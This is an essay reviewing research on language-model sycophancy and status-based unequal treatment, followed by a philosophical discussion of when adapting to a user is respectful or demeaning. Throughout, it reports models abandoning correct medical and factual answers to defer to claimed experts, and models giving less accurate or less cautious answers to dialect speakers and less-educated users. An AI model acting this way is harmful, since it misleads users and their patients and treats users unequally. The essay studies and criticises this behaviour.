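The usual experiment starts with a question that has a known answer. The researcher first asks it plainly, then asks it again with a wrong answer attached and a few words about who believes it, and counts how often the model switches from the correct answer to the wrong one. Varying only the believer's rank makes this a counterfactual test. If a model switches 40% of the time for both a medical student and a physician, it gives in too easily, but rank doesn't affect how often.

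Researchers can also attach a right answer, which tests whose corrections the model accepts. Fewer studies do this.

### When somebody else is the expert

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested 11 open-weight models on four sets of exam questions, one in algebra, one in law and two in medicine. After each question, they added one line saying that a person of a certain rank thought a particular answer was correct, without giving reasons. Each field had four ranks, which ran from high schooler to professor in algebra and from undergraduate law student to senior legal counsel in law. They asked every question nine times, once without the added line and twice for each rank, with the person suggesting the right answer one time and a wrong answer the other.

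The table gives the percentage of correct answers from two of the models on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions.

| Who suggests an answer | DeepSeek-R1 (8B), right suggestion | DeepSeek-R1 (8B), wrong suggestion | Gemma-2-9B, right suggestion | Gemma-2-9B, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 54.3 | 54.3 | 62.3 | 62.3 |
| First-year medical student | 41.6 | 52.4 | 54.0 | 64.7 |
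| Third-year medical student | 49.4 | 51.0 | 63.3 | 61.7 |
| Chief medical resident | 65.9 | 45.0 | 69.0 | 58.5 |
| Board-certified physician | 92.4 | 18.7 | 89.6 | 39.8 |

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing when a physician suggested a wrong answer, but it fell by only two points when a first-year student made the same suggestion. For wrong suggestions, most of the effect appears between the top two levels, resident and physician, although Mammen and colleagues describe a steady gradient.

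Rank mattered much less in some other tests. In algebra, DeepSeek-R1's score fell 20.9 points when a high schooler suggested a wrong answer and 22.8 points when a professor did. The researchers took each answer from the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters, so models that normally reason at length before answering couldn't do so. Some of these models scored close to chance even without a suggestion.

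Reasoning doesn't always help, though. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026), a follow-up on three small models, found that a physician's wrong hint cut accuracy from roughly 60% to between 15% and 34%. The researchers then asked the models to work step by step. In one case, Qwen3-8B correctly took a newborn's caramel-smelling nappies as a sign of maple syrup urine disease, but with a physician's wrong hint, it attributed the smell to a different disorder that fitted the physician's answer.

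In all of these tests, the expert is a third party. They show what might happen when a patient types "my consultant says it's fine", but not what happens when the user is the consultant. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, compared the two kinds of claim on eight models, including GPT-5.4, by crediting the same wrong answer either to a "verified source" or to a user claiming to be an expert in the field. In most of the models, the verified source changed more answers than the user's claim did. OLMo-2 reacted about equally to both, and Gemini-3.1-Pro to neither. Results for outside experts therefore probably exaggerate how much a user's own rank matters.

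### When the user claims to be the expert

The best evidence that a user's claim of expertise can matter comes from medicine. In *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026) had the user suggest a wrong answer to an exam question, with or without the words "I am a Medical Expert". They measured how often each model adopted the wrong suggestion on questions it had previously answered correctly. To get the model's score, they subtracted an allowance for instability, estimated from how often it switched to a wrong answer that nobody had suggested.

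The claim of expertise raised the score from 0.04 to 0.27 for DeepSeek V3.1, from 0.10 to 0.31 for Mistral Large 3 and from 0.03 to 0.17 for GPT-5.2. The paper's text puts GPT-5.2 at or below 0.05, but the 0.17 in its table fits the 11-point drop in accuracy listed there. GPT-4o, an older model, rose only from 0.03 to 0.06. The paper also reports that versions of Qwen 3 trained to reason at length were especially vulnerable to the claim, but its appendix lists identical scores for those models with and without it, so that finding is doubtful.

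The models resisted the wrong answer much better when the researchers moved the user's expertise into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a chat. These instructions described the user as a medical expert, and the user offered only the wrong answer. If assistants receive stored facts about users in a similar way, a job title in memory may influence them less than one the user mentions while disagreeing.

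*PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) tested 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions. The user claimed to be an experienced professional, such as a physician, and confidently asserted a wrong answer. GPT-5 adopted that answer 4% of the time, GPT-4 80%, and the smallest Qwen model 94%. Newer and larger models clearly resisted better. But the benchmark compares these prompts only with a neutral version that suggests no answer. A confident user who mentioned no profession might have swayed GPT-4 just as much, so the figures can't separate deference to status from ordinary sycophancy.

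*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) compares users who push back in different ways on economics questions. Models were generally more likely to yield to an assertive user than to a neutral one, and more likely still to a user who claimed to be an expert in the field. The pattern varied by model. For GPT-5.4, the claim of expertise changed only how sharply the model's likelihood of yielding rose with its uncertainty.

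### Why some studies find no effect

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *When Truth Is Overridden*, an AAAI conference paper. They gave seven small models academic exam questions, each preceded by a user's wrong opinion. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. Each model's rate varied by at most 4.4 percentage points among users who claimed to be beginner, intermediate or advanced.

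Joswin and colleagues, who trace deference to a model's late layers, think the wording explains the conflict. In the AAAI experiment, the user's field often had nothing to do with the question, so someone who worked in machine learning might give an opinion on school biology. The users also stated their own credentials, which a model may discount because anyone can claim to be a professor. Joswin and colleagues add that the AAAI levels described competence rather than institutional rank, but this is less convincing because one of the advanced users was a professor of computer science.

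The position of the user's opinion in the prompt may also matter. Wang and colleagues put it before the question, while the studies that found strong effects of rank put it after. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that moving an authority's claim from the beginning of the prompt to the end made all five models tested more deferential, by up to 9.9 percentage points. This doesn't show that the gap between high and low ranks also grows.

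*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, October 2026) also found that claimed expertise had little effect on accuracy. The study put about 42,000 short factual questions to 14 models, with the user's opinion after the question. The user claimed expertise in the relevant area, in a different area, or in neither. Accuracy differed by at most two percentage points between these versions, whether the opinion was right or wrong. This null result is harder to explain away than the first, because neither a mismatch between the user's expertise and the question nor the order of the prompt can account for it.

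How the user phrased the opinion mattered more. Models followed users who were "very sure" more than users who weren't. They agreed most when the user presented the opinion as shared, saying "we think" and asking what "we" think the answer is. When the opinion was wrong, that wording lowered accuracy by 29 points, compared with 16 points for a wrong answer credited to an outside expert.

The choice of models explains part of the disagreement. In the healthcare study, when users claimed to be medical experts, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.24 to 0.49, but the score of a Llama model of the same size rose only from 0.21 to 0.22. Wang and colleagues also tested an 8B Llama model. Yet in the follow-up by Joswin and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B lost the most accuracy of the three models tested when given a physician's wrong hint. 8B Llama models therefore seem to react strongly to a physician described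 in the third person but hardly at all to a user who claims expertise.

But Qwen models were also among the 14 in the October study, where claiming expertise had very little effect. Perhaps the effect depends on the subject, because "medical expert" has a clear meaning on a licensing question, while "an expert in this area" is an odd claim to make about a piece of trivia. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

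The studies also measure agreement on different sets of questions. Wang and colleagues included all questions, even ones the model would have got wrong anyway, which can hide an effect on questions it can answer correctly. One of their models agreed with users 95.1% of the time, so a user's rank could hardly raise the rate further. Christophe and colleagues included only questions that the model had first answered correctly.

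The results suggest that merely claiming expertise has little effect on how much models agree with a user on general-knowledge questions. With at least some models, it can have a large effect on medical questions, where a wrong answer does more harm.

### Sounding educated

In *Sounding vs. Being an Expert*, Maraia, Zanzotto and Ranaldi (2026) found that some open-weight models deferred more to users with a sophisticated tone than to users who explicitly claimed expertise. They tested the models on questions from TruthfulQA, varying the user's stated credentials separately from the register, meaning how formal and sophisticated the writing was. The results also differed significantly between regional varieties of Spanish and of Portuguese, so the same model may respond differently to status in different places.

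This makes the null results less reassuring. In the October study, the self-declared experts and non-experts wrote nearly identical sentences, so the test couldn't detect a reaction to educated prose. The professional who asked about "concurrent use" of warfarin and ibuprofen claimed no expertise, but might still win an argument with the assistant that the school leaver would lose.

### What happens when the assistant knows the user?

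An assistant with memory can draw on more than one message. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students at US colleges use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which the community thought the poster was in the wrong. They counted the replies that didn't suggest the user was at fault.

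Adding a memory profile drawn from a student's chats raised the share of such replies by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference for GPT-5.1. For some models, even unrelated conversations increased agreement a little, so part of the effect may come from a longer prompt.

The students also rated how closely explanations of political issues from two of the models matched their own views. The match was closer when a model had an accurate picture of the student's politics. Neither gender nor political leaning had a significant effect on this mirroring, or on agreement in the advice task. But a study of 38 people could easily miss a moderate difference between groups, and because all of them were at college, it couldn't compare users with more and less education.

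In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) instead gave nine models random profiles of invented users, which combined age, education, social class, personality and other traits. Another model then compared replies written with and without a profile. Here again, 50% means no difference.

When people asked for personal advice, the reply written with a profile of the user was more emotionally validating in 65.8% of pairs, but more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 26.8%. Models with a profile were therefore kinder but also more willing to disagree. In debates, the reply written with a profile was more open to the user's position in 70.4% of pairs. Kelley and Riedl think the model's role explains the difference. In their view, a profile makes a model more independent as an adviser and more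 accommodating as a peer. That's plausible, but they compared different tasks and didn't vary the model's role within the same task, so something else about debates could be responsible.

In a check on one large Qwen model, a purely demographic profile made the model more open to a disagreeing user in 83.5% of pairs, while a neutral text made no difference. But over ten rounds of argument, a profile alone didn't significantly increase how often the model changed sides, though arguments based on the user's personal experience did. On factual questions, profiles didn't consistently increase sycophancy.

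Because the profiles were random, these results show the effect of giving a model information about the user, but not whether it agrees more with a professor than with a cleaner.

### Who loses?

Most experiments on deference measure a harm to high-status users. If a model accepts a nurse's mistaken belief that warfarin and ibuprofen are safe together, it may not warn the nurse about the bleeding risk, and the nurse's patients could also be harmed. In the MIT tests, by contrast, some models gave worse answers to users with little schooling.

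People with low status face the opposite problem if a model ignores them when they're right. Anderson lists dismissing people's testimony as one effect of a hierarchy of esteem. The forum post *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated* measures both harms in Llama-2-13b-chat. In one of its maths problems, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18. Llama answers correctly, and the user insists, without any argument, that the answer is 22.

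The experimenter steered Llama's internal activations towards its representation of an educated or an uneducated user, rather than having the user mention education. In a follow-up, the experimenter swapped the numbers, so that Llama had said 22 and the user correctly insisted on 18.

| How the experimenter steered Llama | Accepts a wrong correction | Accepts a right correction |
|---|---|---|
| Towards an educated user | 97% | 99.5% |
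| No steering | 62% | 86% |
| Towards an uneducated user | 39% | 64% |

An equally strong push in a random direction changed almost nothing. Llama rejected more than a third of valid corrections from users it took to be uneducated and almost none from users it took to be educated. But it also accepted wrong corrections from the educated users almost as often as valid ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates was only 2.5 points for them, compared with about 25 points for the uneducated users.

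One reader replied that a coding assistant ought to listen more to good programmers. Listening more to an expert can be reasonable, but Llama's replies were shortest in the condition where it conceded most often, which suggests that it wasn't rechecking the sum. A larger problem is that the experiment used one old model and one kind of question. It also steered the model internally, which is very different from a user telling it that they left school at sixteen.

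The endorsement study offers some indirect support. When a first-year medical student suggested the right answer, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on MedQA fell by 12.7 points, as if the student's support counted against an answer. Llama-3.1-8B and two Gemma models also did worse with the student's correct suggestion than without it. But the student is again a third party, not the user, and several other models did better when the student was right.

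More recent evidence about users themselves points the other way. Seo and colleagues tested both right and wrong opinions and found that users who said they weren't experts persuaded the models about as well as those who said they were. Users who said they weren't sure were the least persuasive. If people with less schooling hedge more when they talk about medicine or law, models could agree with them less even if their status had no effect.

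Making models more resistant to users' suggestions could also make it harder for users to correct them. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*. Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer suggested by the user 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a credible source such as a textbook, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 avoided many errors but also rejected valid corrections. A school leaver who was right about a drug interaction would find it hard to persuade Opus 5, even by quoting a textbook.

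## Why do models treat users differently?

The differences probably build up at several stages, from the model's training text to the user profile it receives just before replying. Researchers have shown that changes at some of these stages alter a model's answers, but for other stages they have only a plausible explanation. Nothing in the research suggests that a developer told a model to give worse answers to people with little schooling.

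### Training text

Much of the text that models learn to predict consists of questions followed by answers. A carefully written question on a specialist forum probably gets better answers than a hurried one elsewhere. A model that has learned this pattern would follow a professional-sounding question about warfarin with a professional-sounding answer, without needing to judge who deserves one. This explanation fits the finding that models mirror the weaker vocabulary and organisation of less fluent requests, but it is still a hypothesis. A proper test would require training a model on text without the pattern.

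Some dialects are rare in the text used to train models. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used a classifier to search 12 large public collections of training text for African American English, which they call African American Language. It made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents, and 0.0009% in a collection restricted to educational pages. About 9% of the US population speaks it.

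Even these figures may be too high. When three native speakers checked samples from one collection, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts the classifier had picked out. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Of the texts that did contain the dialect, the speakers thought 51% were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some of these came from companies trying to sound cool on social media.

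Before training, developers also filter web text to remove junk and abuse. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters, and 13 were more likely to discard African American English than the English associated with white Americans. Filters may not be the main problem, though. Most of them were more likely to keep transcripts of natural speech than lyrics or tweets, but such transcripts are rare online to begin with.

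### Where does the dialect gap come from?

Models reason less well in African American English, possibly because little of their training text is in that dialect. In August 2026, *The Dialect Tax* looked for the source of the gap at each stage of a model's development. The paper compared Standard American English with African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. Its accuracy test covered only African American English and used 1,200 pairs of problems in maths, logic, programming and planning. The table shows the percentage of problems that some of the models got right when they reasoned step by step.

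| Model | Standard English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1 | 86.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.1 | 79.6 |

All eight models scored lower overall in African American English than in Standard English, with or without step-by-step reasoning. Scores were higher in African American English for five of the 64 combinations of model, task and reasoning method. The largest exception was on planning, where Qwen 3 8B scored 74.7% in African American English and 68.9% in Standard English.

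One possible cause is the way models split text into tokens. African American English needs slightly more tokens per word than Standard English, while Indian and Singaporean English need fewer tokens for the same text. The paper tested this by feeding text to nine models one character at a time. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, so how the models split words when answering doesn't seem to be the main cause.

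The paper also calculated how training on each problem would adjust a model. The adjustments for two versions of the same problem, one in Standard English and one in the dialect, were less similar than those for two unrelated problems in Standard English (0.35 against 0.57, where 1 means identical). This suggests that what a model learns from Standard English carries over poorly to the dialect. But unrelated problems from the same benchmark often share a format, which probably makes their adjustments more alike. The paper also trained no models, so its results don't show when the gap arises, though it concludes that the "tax" builds up at every stage.

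### Reward models

A reward model is useful only if it gives the better of two answers the higher score. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 questions, each with a better and a worse answer, before and after software translated the questions and answers into African American English. Accuracy fell by about four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

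A reward model scored answers to a request for help interpreting blood test results. It gave a higher score to the one that recommended a healthcare professional when the answers were in Standard English, but to the one that cheerfully offered to review the results when they were in African American English. Training on scores like these could make an assistant less careful with some users' health.

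Mire and colleagues suggest that the drop may be partly due to a lack of African American English in the data that reward models learn from. That's plausible, but they didn't test it by adding more of that data. They also translated the answers into African American English, whereas assistants usually reply in Standard English even to someone who writes in dialect, so the effect in real training might be smaller. Results were mixed on pairs of texts written by people, with nine of the 17 models giving higher scores to the African American English version and six to the Standard English one.

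*The Dialect Tax* kept the answer fixed and changed only the dialect of the question. The ten reward models it tested tended to give higher scores when programming questions were in Standard English and when logic and planning questions were in African American English, but the differences were small. I think this matters less than it sounds, because training usually compares several answers to the same question. A reward model that lowered the score of every answer to a dialect question by the same amount would do little harm. It is more serious when a reward model gives the wrong answer a higher score than the right one, as in the blood test example.

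### Do raters reward agreement?

A popular explanation of sycophancy is that raters reward answers that confirm their beliefs. If so, training may also teach an assistant to guess from cues what a person will accept. It would then agree when someone who sounds like a doctor makes a mistake, and it might repeat a popular misconception to someone who sounds uneducated.

That explanation would account for both deference to experts and worse answers for people with little schooling. If it is right, raters should also prefer agreeable answers even when the user is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, checked this in three public datasets of human choices between answers, using an AI grader to score how far each answer agreed with the user's claims.

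Raters had only a weak preference for agreement. In Anthropic's dataset, they chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and the preference was often strongest where the user was right.

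This weakens the simple explanation but doesn't rule it out. When users were wrong about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Raters also leaned further towards agreement when the user seemed unwilling to be contradicted, which is close to rewarding answers that the user seems likely to accept. However, the study didn't compare users of different status or train a model on these choices to see what it would learn.

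Developers now often use another model to rate answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write scoring rules for 20 appealing values, such as supportiveness and empathy. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but the rules for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". On average, a small Llama model wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time when trained on rules that emphasised these values, compared with 36.9% when the rules emphasised the opposite values. The team had picked values likely to cause problems, and when they tested 20 random ones, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. So the experiment shows that well-meant rules can cause sycophancy, but not how often they do.

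Post-training can also reduce unequal treatment, as it did with gender stereotypes in OpenAI's name tests.

The largest effect in the Meta study came after training, when a short profile of the user was placed directly before the question. This raised wrongful agreement by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text itself didn't cause the rise. A long technical conversation between the profile and the question roughly halved the profile's effect. The users were invented and the questions were designed to elicit agreement, so these figures don't show how often models wrongly agree because of a user's profile in ordinary use.

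### Can researchers see what a model thinks of the user?

A model can also react to a user whom nobody has described to it. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for internal estimates of the user in Llama-2-Chat-13B. They had language models write thousands of conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or social class. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict these attributes from Llama's activations. The best probes identified each attribute correctly at least 94% of the time.

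The researchers changed Llama's estimate of the user by steering its activations towards, say, "college-educated" or "some schooling". They asked 30 questions for each attribute, steering in each direction. GPT-4 matched the answers to the right kind of user 93% to 100% of the time. In one case, Llama first offered direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but said there were no direct flights after the researchers set the user's class to low.

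The Hawaii answer resembles the warfarin case on a smaller scale, because the user's supposed class changed what the model presented as fact. But the 30-question test shows only that answers shifted in a recognisable direction, and some of those shifts may have been helpful.

The probes are weaker evidence than the altered answers. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) notes that the invented conversations conveyed identity mostly through stereotypes supplied by the models that wrote them. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that the wording of the conversations predicted the users' attributes almost as well as the activations did. A probe might therefore be detecting the mention of a yacht rather than the model's conclusion about the user's class. This doesn't rule out internal estimates, and the objection doesn't apply to the flight example, because the answer changed when the researchers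 changed the activations.

Later work has tested newer models and real conversations, where earlier work used one old model and invented chats. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reads and steers 13 user attributes in three newer open models. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* trained probes on real people's conversations, and the probes generally beat guessing in some of the later layers. Real chats therefore leave some trace of who the user is, but Garg's objection applies here too, since the trace may only reflect what people talked about.

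### How an expert's wrong answer takes over

Models sometimes abandon a correct answer when a physician suggests a wrong one. Joswin and colleagues tried to find where in the model this happens. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each revising the numbers passed up from the layer below. Normally, only the top layer's numbers become a prediction. The logit lens converts a lower layer's numbers into a prediction too, as if the model had stopped there, so researchers can see how the prediction changes from layer to layer.

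The researchers used it on three small models answering multiple-choice medical questions, and tracked the probabilities of the right answer and the physician's wrong one. In Gemma-2-9B, the hint had no measurable effect until layer 28, where the right answer's probability fell sharply and the wrong one's rose sharply. The same shift happened at layer 29 in Qwen3-8B and layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B. The paper calls these late layers, although layer 17 is just past the middle of Llama's 32. Hints from medical students and residents had weaker effects.

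The researchers also trained probes to read the right answer from a model's activations when there was no hint. In Gemma, the probes were over 90% accurate. On questions where the physician's hint had changed the answer, their accuracy fell to about 5% after the takeover, below the 25% expected from guessing. Joswin and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge of the right answer has been "erased".

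That seems too strong. Accuracy so far below chance suggests that the physician's answer is now encoded where the right one used to be, but the medical knowledge could survive elsewhere in a form the probes weren't trained to detect. The paper's own example suggests that it does. When asked about a diabetic patient, Gemma worked out the correct urine chemistry both with and without the hint, but with the hint it then chose an option that contradicted its reasoning.

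To test for a cause, the researchers measured how activations differed between a physician's hint and a first-year student's hint on the same question. Adding that difference to the activations for the student's version lowered accuracy towards the physician's level. Adding the average difference across all questions had almost no effect. These models therefore don't seem to have one general setting for "trust this person more" that a developer could turn down.

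All of this concerns a physician whom the prompt describes in the third person. Wang and colleagues also found that a wrong opinion overrides a model's knowledge in later layers, but their models had no clear internal representation of how expert the user claimed to be. The models responded to grammatical person instead, agreeing more with "I believe" than with "they believe". A model may therefore yield to a physician through a different mechanism from the one that makes it yield to the user.

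### Does it matter if nobody meant it?

The strongest evidence about causes comes from experiments in which changing one thing changed the answers. Such experiments show that user profiles, a model's internal estimates of the user and careless scoring rules can all make it treat people differently or agree with them too readily. The evidence that scarce dialect text, filters and less accurate reward models are causes is weaker, because none of the studies retrained an assistant with any of these problems fixed. The same goes for the suggestion in *Dialect vs Demographics* that explicit identity words trigger safety training. No one has traced Claude 3 Opus's bad science answers to the less educated Iranian user back to any of these causes.

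None of the likely causes requires ill will. The people who built the filters wanted clean text, and the raters picked the answers they liked.

Relational egalitarians have reason to object anyway. Threet argues in *Relational Egalitarianism and Emergent Social Inequalities* that inequalities of power, status and influence can grow from individually innocent choices. For example, people often marry someone they met while studying or at work. If enough people in prestigious professions do so, influence becomes concentrated in certain families and circles, even though nobody meant to exclude anyone. People outside those circles then find it harder to make their interests heard in society's decisions. Threet thinks this can prevent people from standing as equals even if they all treat each other with respect.

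On this view, small differences may not matter much, but they are most worrying when they consistently disadvantage the same group. A three-point gap on a reasoning test is minor for one person on one day, but speakers of African American English could face it every time they use an assistant, on top of the disadvantages they face elsewhere.

Threet accepts that a free society may never get rid of all such inequalities, because doing so would mean telling people whom to befriend, marry or admire. AI companies don't have that excuse. They can change a filter or collect more varied ratings without interfering with anyone's private life, though doing so costs money and may make the model worse at something else.

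## When is adapting to a user respectful, and when is it condescending?

If AI companies tried to close these gaps by making assistants ignore who the user is, they would prevent good adaptation as well as bad. A good pharmacist explains warfarin differently to a nurse than to a worried teenager, and neither has reason to object. Adapting is respectful when it responds to a need the user has stated or shown, and condescending when it rests on a guess about what people like them can understand or ought to know.

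### The case for adapting

A teacher who explains fractions to every pupil in the same words will bore some and confuse others. A surgeon describing a hand operation to a cellist should probably say more about finger movement than most patients want to hear. In both cases, saying the same thing to everyone would mean caring less about what each person needs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* describes the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson's view that respecting people as equals requires trying to find out what their interests are and giving those interests the same weight as anyone else's. An assistant that ignored everything users said about themselves would fail the first requirement.

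Ignoring a user's identity can also mean assuming a default one. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza et al., 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a British user who asks a shopping assistant to buy red pants. In Britain, "pants" means underwear, but an assistant that treats everyone as American will order trousers.

In *Discrimination and Subordination* (2019), the legal philosopher Sophia Moreau describes "structural accommodations", which are policies, practices and physical structures that look neutral but fit a more privileged group's needs and overlook other people's. Her examples include the step at most shop doors, which is no trouble to people who walk, and university meetings from four to six, which suit staff who don't have to collect a child. Usually nobody meant to exclude anyone. In *Discrimination, Subordination and Deliberative Freedom* (2020), a reply to critics, Moreau adds the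 Stetson hat that Canada's mounted police once had to wear, a rule that seemed to suit every officer until Sikhs wanted to join.

An assistant's standard answer also suits some readers better than others. If it uses professional English, readers comfortable with that style won't notice that it suits them. Readers who struggle with it have to ask for a simpler version, which makes them seem to have special needs.

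Moreau doesn't think every such arrangement is unjust. Shops that close at night inconvenience night workers, but if those workers were all judges and emergency doctors, the closures would hardly lower their standing. The closures are more troubling when most night workers are cleaners and guards from groups that people already mistrust. By the same reasoning, a standard answer that people with little schooling can't follow is worse than one that irritates busy lawyers.

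### The case for ignoring identity

Teachers can adapt well because they get to know their pupils. An assistant may know only a user's job title, dialect or a few spelling mistakes, and it infers the rest from what it has learned about groups.

Those guesses are often wrong. Oh and colleagues asked 17 models to identify which of nine national varieties of English a conversation was in. The best model got only around 70% right, and none reached 40% for Canadian English. Newer models may do better, but knowing someone's group still leaves a lot unknown about the person. If, say, 70% of people who mention leaving school early would like a simpler explanation, an assistant that simplifies for all of them talks down to the other 30%.

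A pupil can tell a teacher "I know this already", but users can't easily correct a guess they never see.

The guesses also tend to repeat existing ranks, even when they are accurate on average. Moreau argues that a statistically true stereotype can still help keep a group down. For example, some generalisations about women reflect how their communities raised them, but people treat these generalisations as biological facts and steer women into certain careers. Stereotypes also affect how people interpret behaviour. When a woman leaves that late meeting at ten to six, her colleagues may see a mother abandoning her work, where they would have seen a man leaving early.

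An assistant may even guess what a user wants to hear, which few people would agree to if it asked them first. In Kelley and Riedl's debates, models with a user profile were especially likely to become more open to the user's position if the profile suggested that the user wanted validation.

The cases for and against adapting are both strong, partly because they apply to different things. The case for adapting is mostly about how an assistant phrases its answer, while the case against is strongest when a guess about the user changes what the answer contains. Kelley and Riedl found that models giving advice became kinder but no more agreeable when they had a user's profile. They think a profile should ideally affect only the manner of an answer. The models came close to this in another of their tests, which used posts from people whom online readers had judged to be in the wrong. A profile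 made the replies warmer and more indirect but hardly changed how the models assigned blame.

However, manner and content aren't fully separate. Kelley and Riedl accept that real users may take a warm, hedged reply as agreement. A warning about bleeding could also get lost among reassurances.

### When does a distinction put someone down?

Many of the distinctions people draw are harmless. Few of us object when a state won't license drivers under 16, but it's more troubling if a company avoids hiring women between 20 and 40. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues in *When is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that distinctions like these are wrong when they demean any of the people affected.

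To demean someone, in Hellman's sense, an act must express that they are worth less than others and thereby put them down. This usually takes power or higher status, so an employee who spits at the boss insults the boss but doesn't demean them. What an act expresses depends on its context and on social conventions, so an act can be demeaning without bad motives, and hurt feelings don't determine whether it is. The theory is quite easy to apply to assistants because it doesn't require the model to feel contempt.

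Context also matters for an assistant's tone. Alberts and colleagues point out that one person may welcome the same words that another dislikes, for instance women or older people who have often been patronised.

Moreau agrees that demeaning messages matter but thinks Hellman gives too little attention to groups. If a white employee spits at a Black boss in front of white colleagues, the act can lower the boss's social status despite the boss's higher rank. Moreau also thinks that things other than the message matter. Some restaurants make waitresses wear tight clothes and high heels, a rule that expresses something about women but also slows the waitresses down and takes away a choice their male colleagues have.

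On Moreau's account, when one group is unjustly subordinate to another, four things are usually true:

- The group has less power and less authority, including the authority that makes others listen to you and believe you.
- Its supposed traits attract less consideration or more censure than those of the dominant group.
- Stereotypes make this treatment seem reasonable.
- Structural accommodations suit the dominant group, and make other people's needs look odd.

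Moreau thinks discrimination can fail to treat people as equals in other ways besides subordinating them. It can deny someone a basic good, meaning something they need to be, and be seen as, an equal in their society. It can also deny them a deliberative freedom, roughly the freedom to make decisions about their life without having to work around other people's assumptions about them.

Hellman (2020), in *Moreau's Pluralism about Discrimination*, doubts that these are separate wrongs. One of Moreau's main examples is the lack of clean water in remote Indigenous communities in Canada. Everyone has a right to clean water, so Hellman asks what makes this discrimination as well as a failure to supply a necessity. She answers that it is discrimination because of what the failure expresses about Indigenous people. Moreau replies that Indigenous women need clean water to fulfil a cultural role as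 its keepers, whatever message the government sends.

The warfarin case gives some support to both Moreau and Hellman. As Moreau would stress, the school leaver needs to know about the bleeding risk, whatever leaving it out expresses. But Hellman's question still matters, because an assistant that left the risk out for everybody would be just as dangerous without treating anyone as an inferior.

### Three questions about a difference

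Neither philosopher was writing about chatbots, but their arguments suggest three questions to ask when an assistant treats one user differently from another.

If an assistant treats a user differently because of a cue that isn't relevant to the request, the difference has no obvious point. But relevance isn't enough to justify different treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a restaurant owner whose racist customers would leave if he hired staff of a certain race. Race is then relevant to his profits, but refusing to hire those people is still discrimination. Irrelevance also doesn't fully explain why discrimination is wrong. Moreau notes in *Faces of Inequality* that if irrelevance were what made discrimination wrong, rejecting a white student because of race would be wrong for the same reason as rejecting a Black student, even if it didn't lower the white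 student's status.

**Did the user mention the fact so that the assistant would use it this way?** Moreau thinks it matters whether the costs people bear come from their own choices or from other people's assumptions about who they are. Hellman finds this distinction hard to apply. She asks why a Muslim employee who should pay for her own pilgrimage, because it is her choice, shouldn't also bear the cost of praying during working hours. It is often easier to judge in a chat, because the request usually makes clear why someone mentioned a fact about themselves.

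A rough test for what Hellman calls demeaning is whether someone could truthfully explain the difference in treatment to the user who got less without insulting them. The treatment fails if that user would have good reason to feel insulted, even if they don't, since people who are used to condescension may not react to it.

Treating a user differently is wrong if the honest explanation would insult them. An assistant should also be cautious about acting on information the user gave for another reason, though doing so can be justified to protect someone.

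The questions, like a counterfactual test, only detect differences in how users are treated, so an assistant that gave everyone the same dense paragraph would pass. Moreau's structural accommodations are a reminder to also ask whom the standard answer suits.

### Simpler words and missing facts

If a user writes "I left school at sixteen, so please keep it simple", using shorter words passes on all three questions. If they mention leaving school only in passing, it is weak evidence of how well they read, and they didn't offer it as a guide to how the assistant should write. Many people would resent being told "I used short words because you left school early".

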